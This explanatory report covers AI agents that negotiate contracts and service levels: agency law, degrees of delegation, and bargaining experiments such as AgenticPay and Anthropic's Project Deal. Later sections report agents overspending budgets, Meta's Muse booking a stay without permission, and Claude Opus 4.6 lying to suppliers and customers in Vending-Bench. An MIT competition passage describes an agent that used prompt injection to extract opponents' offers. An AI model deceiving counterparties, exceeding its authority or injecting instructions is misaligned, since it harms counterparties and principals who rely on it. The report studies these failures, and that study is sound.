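# AI systems that negotiate contracts and service levels: authority, disclosure, review and legal effect

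## What does it mean for an AI system to make a commitment?

AI systems that negotiate contracts are programs that trade offers with a person or another program over price, quantity, service quality and other terms. Some only do preparatory work for a human negotiator, while others conclude the deal. Companies have let computers place orders with each other for decades. The United Nations commission for international trade law (UNCITRAL) began discussing the legal questions in the 1990s, and it notes that machines helped form contracts long before that (UNCITRAL, 2025). With large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, these programs can now negotiate in ordinary language over terms that nobody listed in advance.

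In a hypothetical example, a company that rents out servers runs an AI agent, meaning software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions. The agent offers a retailer's purchasing agent, also software, twelve months of hosting at $4,000 a month, with the servers available 99.9% of the time each month. Under the last clause, the contract renews for another year unless the retailer gives notice sixty days before the end. The retailer's agent replies "Agreed". Nobody at either company reads the exchange until the first invoice arrives.

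In contract terms, the first message is an offer, a proposal definite enough that a plain yes completes the deal. The reply is an acceptance. If the retailer's agent had written "agreed, but without the renewal clause", it would have made a new offer for the hosting company's agent to answer. A commitment is a statement or act that creates, changes or ends a contractual duty, and each of these messages is one, or an attempt at one. US state law and UNCITRAL's model statute both lean towards recognising a contract here. If there is one, it binds the hosting company and the retailer, and the programs are not parties to it. Lawyers call the two companies the principals, the persons or firms for whom someone else acts.

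### Actual and apparent authority

Suppose the retailer had told its agent to spend no more than $5,000 a month and never to accept automatic renewal, but the agent accepted automatic renewal anyway. Did the agent have the power to do so?

Agency law, which developed around human representatives, divides that question into actual and apparent authority. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of US common law, a representative has actual authority when she reasonably believes, from what the principal has conveyed to her, that the principal wishes her to act as she does. She has apparent authority when the counterparty reasonably believes that she may act for the principal and can trace that belief to something the principal said or did. A purchasing manager with a private limit of $5,000 who signs a $6,000 contract has no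 actual authority for it, but the contract may still bind her employer if the employer introduced her to suppliers as the person who buys its hosting. Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. If the employer dismisses the manager on Monday and tells no supplier, it may still be bound by what she signs on Tuesday.

Stern and Greenwood, in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, illustrate apparent authority with a bar manager who tells a distributor that she may buy new products for the bar. On the Restatement's wording, her word alone is not enough, because the distributor's belief must be traceable to something the bar did, such as giving her the manager's job. Likewise, an AI agent's own claim that it has authority to sign proves little, but a retailer's decision to connect the agent to its supplier accounts under the retailer's name could be good evidence of that authority.

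All of this is analogy, though, because an AI agent is not a legal agent. The Restatement describes agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to have another person act for them and the other consents. Software is not a legal person and cannot consent. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, write that computer scientists use "agent" for a tool that augments what people can do, while legal agency extends the principal's own legal personality. They worry that blurring the two could lead to software gaining legal personhood and companies using it to avoid responsibility. Air Canada tried something similar when a customer claimed a discount that its chatbot had wrongly promised him. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument.

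US statutes add to the confusion by calling any program that acts without an individual's review an "electronic agent," although such a program is still a tool. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that this definition is not limited to AI and also covers automated supply-chain purchasing.

The analogy holds better for apparent authority than for actual authority. Actual authority depends on what the representative reasonably believes, and it is hard to say what that would mean for a language model. The practical substitute is a record of what the principal permitted. Apparent authority depends on what the principal did and what the counterparty could see, neither of which depends on what goes on inside the software. In the hosting case, the supplier cannot see the instruction against renewal. It sees an account in the retailer's name that answers purchasing questions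 and has perhaps bought hosting before.

The company that operates the AI may still be a legal agent. Stern and Greenwood argue that a firm running a shopping agent for its customers might legally be each customer's agent. The firm would then owe each customer a fiduciary duty, an obligation to act in the customer's interest. To decide this, a court would look at the terms the customer agreed to and how the customer set up the software. Some providers already state an agency relationship in their terms of service.

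### Four degrees of delegation

How much the retailer hands over is a separate choice from whether it uses AI at all. There are roughly four degrees:

1. The system advises. It compares hosting offers and recommends one, and an employee does the rest.
2. The system drafts. It writes the counter-offer or fills in the order form, and an employee edits and sends it.
3. The system negotiates and a person accepts. It exchanges messages with the supplier until the terms look settled, and then an employee reads them and says yes or no.
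4. The system accepts within limits. It concludes the contract itself, provided that the price, the length and the other terms stay inside bounds that the retailer fixed beforehand.

Consumer shopping products differ in how much they can do without the user's approval, though most buy at a listed price and don't negotiate. Google's Universal Cart tracks prices and stock across several shops but does not buy on its own, while Amazon's Alexa for Shopping buys automatically once a product falls to the price the user has set, according to Infostart's *Ismét ügynökök figyelik minden lépésünket* (2026). OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in the United States on 13 November 2026 for a limited group of subscribers, falls between the two. Media News' *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* reports that the agent assembles the purchase, then the user checks the goods, the amount and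 the card, and confirms with a face scan or a fingerprint.

Walmart's *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announced Agent Profiles, which let a customer register an outside AI assistant on their account. Customers can require approval for every purchase or let the assistant buy without approval up to a limit such as $50, $100 or $200, as The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* reports. Requiring approval is the default, and Media News adds that Walmart may ask for further confirmation even below the limit.

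That setting matters most because it determines whether a person or the system accepts the deal. If a person accepts, the system's mistakes are only proposals, which the person can refuse with little lost beyond time. If the system accepts, its output is the legal act, and getting out of the deal requires the counterparty's consent or a legal ground. An employee who would have struck out a renewal clause may discover it only on an invoice. The same model, with the same limits, can also accept the same bad clause from many suppliers before anyone checks. UNCITRAL's model law makes a similar distinction, defining an automated system as one that can act without a person needing to review or intervene.

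An AI system can commit a company by making an offer as well as by accepting one. If the retailer's agent writes "we will take twelve months at $3,800" and the supplier accepts, there may be a contract before the employee who was supposed to approve the deal has reviewed it. To keep that decision with a person, the retailer therefore has to control what the system sends, for instance by including a statement in every message that nothing binds the retailer until a named employee confirms.

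An AI agent's technical access also matters, because an agent that is able to pay can commit its user to a purchase even if the user didn't intend to delegate that decision. Infostart relays the case of Muse, Meta's AI assistant, which booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay for a Meta employee without permission.

### What a service level promises

Besides the price, the hosting offer included a promise about quality of service. A service-level agreement (SLA) is a set of contract terms in which the supplier promises a measured quality of service and a remedy for missing it. A service-level objective is the numerical target for one measured quality, here 99.9% availability in a month. A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so the target allows about 43 minutes of downtime. A two-hour outage would reduce availability to roughly 99.7%. The usual remedy is a service credit, which is a price reduction.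 If the contract sets the credit at 10% of the monthly fee, the retailer gets $400 off. Whether a credit is owed can depend on detailed terms, such as whose monitoring counts and whether planned maintenance counts as downtime.

When a contract sets service levels, AI systems can also make commitments after the contract is signed. In month five, for example, the supplier's system might measure an outage and grant the $400, or the retailer's system might agree to a 99.5% target in return for a lower fee. Either act changes what one company owes the other. UNCITRAL's model law covers the performance of contracts as well as their formation, and names modification and termination as examples.

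The subject here is automated contracting, where an AI system forms or performs a contract. UNCITRAL distinguishes this from contracts to buy AI, such as the one under which the retailer probably licensed its purchasing agent from a software vendor. That licence would have its own price and perhaps its own SLA, but it matters here only when the agent makes an expensive mistake and the retailer asks who must pay for it.

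### Where such systems work in 2026

When UNCITRAL's members prepared the model law between 2022 and 2024, they understood that businesses were using automated contracting mainly for routine, low-risk transactions and for dealings under an agreed framework, such as an online platform. They expected businesses to start using AI for more complicated terms. As of late 2026, most well-documented uses are still routine, low-risk transactions or dealings under an agreed framework.

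Algorithmic trading is the most established example of software that accepts offers within set limits. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes it as algorithms on both sides making deals at prices that neither the buyer nor the seller knows at the time, and says it accounts for a substantial volume of share trading. UNCITRAL also mentions foreign exchange and renewable energy. But the programs Gilbert + Tobin describes are deterministic, so the same inputs give the same order, and they trade standardised products, so a purchase doesn't come with unexpected terms such as a renewal clause. The long record of trading software is therefore weak evidence about language models that negotiate terms.

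The companies that run shopping agents publish how the agents work, but not all shops accept them. Amazon has blocked Muse, and NDTV Profit's *Black Friday’s AI Paradox* lists eBay, United Airlines and Kohl's among the companies that restrict or block some agents, while Gap and Coach let them browse but not buy. Sales through agents are small so far. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million of orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2026. That is about 0.05% of the $40 billion in payments of all kinds that Stripe processed over the same days a year earlier. The figure covers only one processor, and Stripe's head of economic research called the technology three months old.

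Shoppers are also reluctant to let agents buy without their approval, and few seem to have done so, though the option exists. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) cites a survey by Okta, an identity-management company, in which 31% of consumers said they were likely to let an agent complete a purchase without reviewing it and 67% said they were unlikely to. They have some reason for caution. NDTV Profit reports on a Visa study of 22 models in which shopping agents failed in about 43% of test runs.

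It is harder to tell whether AI systems in customer service make commitments. A system that grants a refund does, because it gives up money the company could have kept. Walmart (2025) wrote that agents in its Customer Support Assistant were routing and resolving queries and increasingly acting autonomously, and it now describes them as increasingly handling tasks from end to end. An operator's account of its own system is stronger evidence than a vendor's account of a customer's, but Walmart doesn't mention refunds or say how much the software may give away in either statement. The clearest public cases are accidental commitments. Besides Air Canada's chatbot, Desai and Riedl cite a 2026 press account of an online business whose founder honoured prices that its AI tools had misquoted to customers.

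Supplier negotiation comes closest to the hosting case, but it is also where actual deployment is hardest to separate from marketing, because the published accounts rely largely on vendors' own claims. The best-known vendor is Pactum, whose software negotiates with the "long tail" of suppliers whose contracts are too small to occupy a human buyer. Fortune (2021) reported that Walmart was a customer and gave the gains as stated by Pactum's chief executive. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) still attributes Walmart's use of the software to Pactum's website. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), an academic study of bargaining between language models, presents the Walmart deployment as fact but also cites Pactum's website. It names Boeing and BP as large buyers whose procurement negotiations other vendors manage, again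 citing vendors' websites.

Some outside evidence comes from Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, which relays a report that Walmart's chatbot was closing deals in days instead of weeks. It seems safe to believe that Walmart has used such software with real suppliers, but the evidence for the scale and the savings comes mostly from Pactum. There is less evidence about other companies. Gain, an Israeli vendor, told Modern Retail that it had worked with a major US retailer it could not yet name. Guitar Center's technology chief said his company still deals with vendors through ordinary purchase orders and shipping notices.

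A company's use of AI agents in real deals doesn't show how much authority it delegated to them. PYMNTS reports in *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) that agents are already closing supplier deals at scale while companies work out how much authority to give them. Liang and Xu note that production systems come with approval rules, cost checks and points where a person must sign off, so a person may well have approved a deal "closed by AI". Their survey's plainest example of full delegation on both sides is an experiment, Anthropic's Project Deal, in which employees' AI agents traded the employees' own belongings.

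## How good are the bargains that AI systems strike?

Whether it is sensible to let an AI agent close a deal alone depends partly on how well it bargains, which economists can measure in a few simple ways.

Suppose a seller will take no less than $50 for a used desk and a buyer will pay no more than $80. These are their reservation prices, the worst price each would accept. At $60, the seller gains $10 and the buyer gains $20, and the $30 they gain between them is the bargaining surplus. At $75, the seller would gain $25 and the buyer $5, so the price changes how they divide the surplus but not its size.

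Other terms can change the total surplus. If delivery is worth $10 to the buyer and costs the seller $4, adding it to the deal raises the surplus by $6, to $36. Trades like this are easy to miss because neither side knows what the other wants or has much reason to be frank about its own preferences.

Delay reduces the surplus. Economists usually model this with a discount factor, a number that multiplies both sides' gains for every round of offers after the first. With a factor of 0.9, a deal at $60 in the third round is worth $8.10 to the seller and $16.20 to the buyer, so $5.70 of the original $30 is lost. An agent can also do worse than making no deal, for instance by selling the desk for $45.

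### Simple contracts

Liang and Xu tested AI agents on all of these measures in a game between a manufacturer and a retailer. The manufacturer makes a product for $30 a unit and the retailer sells it for $60. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment. The retailer knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40, while the manufacturer knows only that the two are equally likely. They take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing if they don't agree. The prompts included the profit formulas, both sides' discount factors, and an instruction to reject any contract that would lose them money.

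The study covers 9,840 negotiations. In its main block of 2,160, each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained against a copy of itself. The agents agreed 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the attainable surplus, before any deduction for delay. They took 2.98 rounds on average, while perfectly rational players who drew the right conclusions from each other's offers would have taken 1.25.

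| Models | Agreement | Average rounds | Surplus captured, ignoring delay | Contracts that lost money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max) | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B) | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Baseline (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B) | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |

Liang and Xu attribute the extra rounds to the agents' opening offers as sellers. In theory, the manufacturer should begin with an offer that suits only a retailer expecting high demand. That retailer accepts at once, and a retailer expecting low demand makes a counter-offer in round two. The AI sellers instead opened at 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the two cases, which suits neither retailer. This can't be the whole explanation, because negotiations took just as long when the retailer opened.

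The harm from delay depends on how much the parties lose with each extra round. With both discount factors at 0.9, delay used up about 21% of the attainable surplus, and with a very impatient buyer it used up about 34%. Liang and Xu treat these discounted figures as a stress test. Two programs can exchange offers in seconds, so a firm whose software bargains unattended may lose almost nothing from two extra rounds. It would lose more if an employee had to approve every offer.

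The loss-making contracts are more worrying, because the agents had explicit instructions to refuse them. A retailer who expects to sell about 40 units at $60 can take in at most about $2,400, so an agent that agrees to pay $2,500 loses its principal money. Buyers made most of these errors, accepting losing contracts in 5.1% of negotiations, compared with 1.4% for sellers. A seller only has to check that the payment covers its costs, while a buyer has to estimate revenue from uncertain demand.

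Two old models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, account for nearly all of these contracts. GPT-4o-mini agreed to a losing contract in 36.2% of its negotiations, and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%. Neither is a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the only baseline model that reasons, had a rate of 2.9%. Since the two non-reasoning models are also the oldest, the study can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of general progress. Flagship models had a rate of 0.0%, but when Liang and Xu paired flagships from different companies, three of the 1,440 deals lost money for one side, each time with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

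### Contracts with several terms

The game had only two terms, and the agents knew nearly everything about each other. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) removes both simplifications. Its benchmark, AgenticPay, has 160 tasks in online shopping, food delivery, ride-hailing and apartment rental. The agents negotiate price along with terms such as lease length, return policy and delivery speed, and each keeps its own valuation of those terms secret. Some tasks have one buyer and one seller, while others have several of each.

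Agents again agreed easily, with only 0.6% to 8.2% of negotiations running out of time, depending on the model. But their deals captured 57% to 67% of the largest possible joint surplus, even though the models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, all newer than those in the supply-chain game.

AgenticPay's headline score makes the agents look worse still. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came first with 42.3 out of 100. The score is

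γ^(t−1) × (10 + 80Q + 10), with Q = 4 × r_b × r_s

where r_b and r_s are the buyer's and seller's shares of the largest possible surplus, t is the round in which they agree, and γ is a discount factor of 0.99. Only a deal that captures the whole surplus in the first round and splits it equally scores 100. If the buyer took 80% and the seller 20%, a first-round deal would waste nothing and still score only 71. A score of 42.3 therefore doesn't mean that the agents found 42% of the value. The joint surplus is the better guide to waste, and the score mixes waste with inequality, which one of the two parties may be quite happy about.

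Hidden preferences are the most likely reason the agents captured 95% of the value in one study and at most 67% in the other. In the supply-chain game, an agent could calculate a good contract from the formulas in its prompt. In AgenticPay, it had to discover, for example, that the landlord cared a lot about a long lease and the tenant didn't mind one, and then trade a long lease for lower rent. Some of the missing value also comes from the choice of partner rather than the bargaining. In tasks with several buyers and sellers, Liu and colleagues measure each deal against the best possible pairing, so an agent loses points for choosing the wrong partner. The average score fell from 36.4 in one-to-one tasks to 30.7 in these larger markets.

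Business contracts look more like AgenticPay than like the two-term game. In the hosting deal, the notice period and the downtime allowance could each be worth more to one company than to the other, and an agent that negotiates only the monthly fee would miss this. However, Liu and colleagues say their four settings may not capture procurement between businesses.

People don't necessarily bargain better than AI systems. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people and several leading language models play the same trading games. The two groups achieved similar total surplus, though the models traded more conservatively. Purpose-built statistical programs beat both with aggressive offers that the other players often rejected. People do seem to adapt better to their position. *LLM Rationalis?*, which compared human negotiators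 with four models, found that the models made offers at the extremes of the range where a deal was possible, regardless of their bargaining power.

### Project Deal

All of these experiments used imaginary goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco let AI agents sell their real belongings. In December 2025 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for the agents and gave each agent $100 to spend. The agents then posted items, haggled in ordinary language and closed deals in Slack, the company's chat system. No human approved anything or could step in.

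The market ran four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead. Only one of the four runs was real, an all-Opus one, and participants didn't learn which until they had filled in a survey about all four. In the real run, the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. People then brought in the goods, including a snowboard that went to an employee who already owned an identical one.

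People represented by the weaker model got worse prices. Across the 161 items that sold in at least two runs, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each gap is roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. In the most striking case, one seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Because the models were assigned at random, these differences can't be put down to Opus users having better things to sell. Haggling skill may not explain the whole gap, however, because the agents also chose whom to trade with, and Anthropic notes that Opus may have found better opportunities.

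Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice their disadvantage, which raises the question of whether users should be told which model represents them.

The evidence for that conclusion is thin, though it is plausible. Deals that were unfair in opposite directions would also average about 4 on this scale. A better test comes from the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, and ranked what they got in each. Seventeen preferred their Opus run and 11 their Haiku run. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a real but moderate preference.

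The experiment was a pilot with volunteers from an AI company trading cheap goods with colleagues. One asked his agent not to come across as a haggler. Anthropic says it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial, and both models were its own. The price gaps are good evidence about Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 in a friendly market. A supplier trying to exploit a weak purchasing agent might get a much larger price advantage.

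### Whether instructions matter

In Project Deal, the way people told their agents to bargain made little difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had set asking prices about $26 higher, and the advantage was no longer statistically significant once Anthropic accounted for that. Buyers who asked for them didn't pay less.

A competition led by MIT researchers points the other way. For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) asked 253 entrants to write instructions for a negotiating agent. They ran every agent on GPT-4o-mini and had each one negotiate against every other over a chair, a lease and a job offer, for about 120,000 negotiations in all. The count in the version published in 2026 is over 180,000, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Because every agent used the same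 model, the large differences in their results had to come mostly from the instructions.

Agents with warm, friendly instructions reached more deals, so they earned more overall in the lease and job negotiations. However, they got less per deal than colder agents, while dominant agents got more. "The Art of the Deal", an agent instructed to use ruthless tactics, did badly because other agents kept walking away. The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared for every negotiation by ranking its goals and setting a walk-away point. It reached a deal 81% of the time and claimed more value than 93% of the other agents.

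Inject+Voss, the agent that claimed the most value, used prompt injection, a trick that wouldn't work on a person. Prompt injection means placing text where an AI system will read it in order to change what the system does. Inject+Voss sent its opponent what looked like a system instruction to list three offers, from opening bid to best and final, with an assurance that the answers would stay private. It then pushed for the terms the opponent had revealed. Its opponents rated negotiating with it among the worst experiences in the competition.

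Instructions mattered much more in the competition than in Project Deal, perhaps because entrants spent days refining detailed procedures, while Anthropic's employees made a few remarks about tone in a short interview. A request to "negotiate hard" gives an agent much less to work with than NegoMate's checklist did. The choice of model may matter too. GPT-4o-mini accepted the most losing contracts in Liang and Xu's study, so a checklist may have supplied preparation that Opus 4.5 does unprompted. If so, good instructions would matter less as models improve, but nobody seems to have rerun the competition on a current model. The findings on warmth are correlations, and entrants who wrote friendly prompts may have written better prompts in other ways.

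### Walmart's suppliers

Outside the laboratory, the best-documented case is still Walmart's use of Pactum's software. Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues report in *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* that Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers and that about a fifth of them, the small ones, had signed standard terms, often without negotiation. In a pilot, Walmart's international division invited around 100 of these small suppliers to negotiate with a chatbot, and 89 took part. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of them, against a target of 20%, in an average of 11 days. Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending it negotiated and won longer payment terms, averaging 35 days.

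These numbers come partly from Walmart, since DeWitt was a vice president there. Later figures from other sources are higher. Fox Business reported Pactum's claim of average savings of 3% from negotiations with 2,000 Walmart suppliers. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* reports a study of several companies. It says automated negotiation gave Walmart's international division at least 5% more value than traditional negotiation on over $7 billion of spending, and saved the shipping company Maersk 7% to 8% on $1 billion a year. But the article counts online auctions as automated negotiation, so some of these gains may not come from chatbots. Pactum now says on its website that more than 50 large companies run $55 billion of spending through its software, and that Honeywell improved its payment terms by 10%.

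Even the pilot's figures can't show how good the bargains were in the sense used above, because some or all of Walmart's 1.5% saving may be the supplier's loss. The pilot also doesn't show that the chatbot bargains better than a person, because the usual alternative for these suppliers was no negotiation. That strengthens the business case, since a mediocre negotiator can be worth having if the alternative is none. The chatbot followed structured scripts that Walmart's buyers had helped to prepare, so its results are weak evidence of how well a language model that makes up its own offers would bargain.

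The 64% agreement rate is not directly comparable with the 98.9% in the supply-chain game, because in the game a profitable deal always existed and failure left both sides with nothing. A real supplier can turn the chatbot down and keep its existing terms.

MIT CTL's *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* reports that Walmart's software agrees on replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin goods without human approval, while a person approves the final agreement at Maersk.

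### Unequal models and unequal markets

If better models get better prices, people and firms with worse models might lose a little on every deal. Anthropic raises this worry about its own results, and Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes very large differences in negotiating skill between AI agents. The worry assumes that the stronger model reliably gets the better deal and that some people stay stuck with weaker ones.

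The claim that stronger models strike better bargains holds up fairly well among models from one company. Project Deal supports it, and so does a test in which Liang and Xu had GPT-5.2 negotiate with the smaller GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.2 made an average profit of $931 when it sold to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini made $680 when it sold to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 earned more partly because it held out longer.

Between companies, it is less clear what "stronger" means. In negotiations between flagship models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took 67% of the surplus as a buyer, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller. Liang and Xu conclude that a model's maker can matter more than its capability. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because they paired only flagships across companies, never one company's small model with another's best. But they do show that a highly capable model can bargain poorly,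 so buying the most capable one doesn't guarantee good terms.

The way a firm configures its agent can matter more than which model it uses. In one experiment, changing the discount factors in the prompts, which set how patient each agent was, moved the division of the surplus by about 40 percentage points. Switching between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini moved it by about 17. Anyone can tell an agent to be more patient at no cost, but each agent in the experiment knew how patient the other was, and a real counterparty might not know or believe it.

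None of these experiments tested the second assumption, that some people stay stuck with weaker models. Project Deal lasted a week, and people couldn't switch models. In a lasting market, a firm could compare its prices with competitors' and change its agent, although that is harder for a household selling one bicycle. The evidence suggests that someone using a company's small model against someone using its large one should expect somewhat worse prices, but it doesn't show that markets will be unequal.

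Almost all the contracts that lost money for one side came from models that are now several generations old, so a firm using a recent reasoning model faces much less risk of such a loss, at least when the sums are as clear as they were in the supply-chain game. But the newer models in AgenticPay still left at least a third of the possible surplus unclaimed when they had to discover what the other side wanted. If the hosting company and the retailer both upgrade, they may find a better contract, but one company's gain on the monthly fee is still the other's loss. Liang and Xu expect each AI company's characteristic share to shift as it updates its models, so a firm that chose its agent for its bargaining record would have to check that record again after every update.

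## Do AI negotiators stay within their instructions and keep their promises?

An AI agent with a good bargaining record can still be unsafe to leave unsupervised. It might spend more than its principal allowed, make false statements to the other side, be tricked, or break the contract later.

Some of these failures are mistakes that harm the agent's own principal, such as misjudging what a contract is worth. A more capable model or a calculation tool may prevent them. Other failures help the principal at the counterparty's expense, as when an agent keeps the goods and withholds the last payment. A more capable model won't necessarily do this less often, because it can be profitable. The agent's operator has to forbid it, or the contract has to make it unprofitable.

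### Exceeding limits

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents obey a spending limit, the simplest instruction a principal can give. Nine models negotiated prices for real cars, electronic devices and homes. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The researchers told the buyer to get the lowest price it could and to reject anything over its budget, and told the seller never to sell below cost. Each model played both roles against every model, including itself, over 50 products and five budgets. The budgets ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, no price could satisfy both agents' instructions, so the only correct outcome was no deal.

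Most models rarely broke their limits. As buyers, the two DeepSeek models and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini exceeded their budgets in 0.4% to 3.0% of cases. The rate was 4.8% for Qwen2.5-14B, 6.3% for GPT-3.5 and 11.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. As sellers, the models went below cost in between 0.3% (o4-mini) and 7.9% (Qwen2.5-7B) of cases.

These averages understate the risk when a limit is tight. All the budget violations came from the three budgets below the retail price. At the lowest budget, Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost almost 18.5% of the time, and even o4-mini occasionally did, though it never did at any other budget.

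GPT-4o-mini had the lowest overspending rate, at 0.4%, but it often accepted losing contracts in Liang and Xu's supply-chain game. This is probably because an agent can check a budget by comparing the price with a single number, while in the supply-chain game it had to work out what the contract was worth. GPT-4o-mini also closed fewer deals than most models in Zhu and colleagues' test, so it had fewer chances to overspend.

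An agent can stay within its budget and still overpay. When buyers had a budget 20% above the retail price, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and both Qwen models sometimes paid more than retail. In the conversations Zhu and colleagues examined, overpayment often began when the seller asked for the buyer's budget. The buyer revealed it, despite being told not to unless necessary. The seller then raised its offer towards that figure, and the buyer accepted without objection.

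Generous budgets seem to weaken bargaining even in models that never overpay. Averaged over all the models, buyers got smaller discounts as their budgets grew, and the largest average discount was nearly nine percentage points above the smallest. Part of that gap may arise because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price needs a discount to close any permitted deal. But Zhu and colleagues also saw buyers with ample budgets accept the first price they could afford. A principal might therefore do better to give the agent a target price and enforce the real limit outside the model.

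By contrast, some weak buyers, especially Qwen2.5-7B, often kept haggling after the seller had stated its final price, until the 30-round limit ended the conversation. This wastes computing time but doesn't commit the principal to anything.

Zhu and colleagues also estimated how much a weak agent costs its user. Across 39 cases in which all the pairings they compared reached a deal, their baseline was a negotiation between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest bargainers. Buyers represented by GPT-3.5 or one of the Qwen models paid a DeepSeek-R1 seller 1.1% to 2.1% more than the baseline. Sellers represented by those models got 6.9% to 14.1% less from a DeepSeek-R1 buyer.

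Zhu and colleagues describe the sellers' shortfall as reduced profit, but the percentages are changes in price, so the percentage loss of profit is larger. For example, if a dealer buys a car for $18,000 and would normally sell it for $20,000, a weak agent that gets 7% less loses the dealer $1,400, or 70% of the $2,000 profit. The comparison also leaves out deals that a weak agent failed to close.

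All nine models date from 2025 or earlier. The flagship models Liang and Xu tested, released in late 2025, almost never accepted a losing contract, which suggests that simple overspending is now rare among the best models. Newer models still accept bad contracts when the contract's value depends on uncertain events.

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, tested three 2026 models on this question: Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the ContractSim simulation, a customer with $200 and a caterer negotiate prices, five weekly deliveries and six payments. The caterer makes pizza, pasta and soup from ingredients that change in price, spoil, and sometimes arrive short. Only the caterer knows how likely each of these events is. The customer assigns a private value to each dish.

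The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15% of the contracts could be expected to leave one side worse off than no contract. Uncertainty accounted for nearly all of these contracts. With little or no randomness, every pairing of models produced contracts that on average benefited both sides. In the hardest setting, with high randomness, low values for the food and a caterer short of capital, only three of the nine pairings did. Even in that setting, a simple program that started with high demands and conceded gradually could find contracts that benefited both sides, without seeing the other side's private information.

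Sajja and colleagues then told the agents to accept a contract only if they expected it to leave them better off, but this made no significant difference. The agents already had instructions to maximise their own gain, so they had probably misjudged the contracts. A firmer prompt is unlikely to solve this problem for a purchasing firm. The firm would do better to give the agent a program that calculates what a contract is worth, or to have a person check the uncertain ones.

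### Misleading the counterparty

Keeping a reservation price secret is an ordinary part of bargaining, and the agents in most of these experiments were told to do it. Claiming to have a rival's quote that doesn't exist is a false statement of fact, and so is telling a customer that a refund is coming when it isn't.

The best-known examples come from Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business for a year and writes to suppliers and customers. Andon Labs, which built it, reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had misstated competitors' prices to get discounts, promised suppliers exclusive business while buying from others, and promised a customer a refund it then decided not to pay. Opus 4.6 also made more money than earlier models, so poor performance doesn't explain its false statements.

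The suppliers and customers in Vending-Bench were simulated, and Andon Labs had told the model to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model, also describes a test with several agents in which Opus 4.6, when told to pursue one narrow goal, was more willing than earlier models to deceive the others. Both accounts show that a 2026 model can mislead a counterparty under that kind of instruction, but not how often a purchasing agent with ordinary instructions would do so.

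AI negotiators sometimes deceive because a person planned it. In the MIT-led competition, the agent Inject+Voss assured opponents that their answers would stay private and then used them, following tactics its human author had written. A firm that wants honest negotiation therefore has to check its own prompts as well as the model. An instruction such as "Get the lowest price by any means" is risky because the software may follow it literally.

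### Being manipulated

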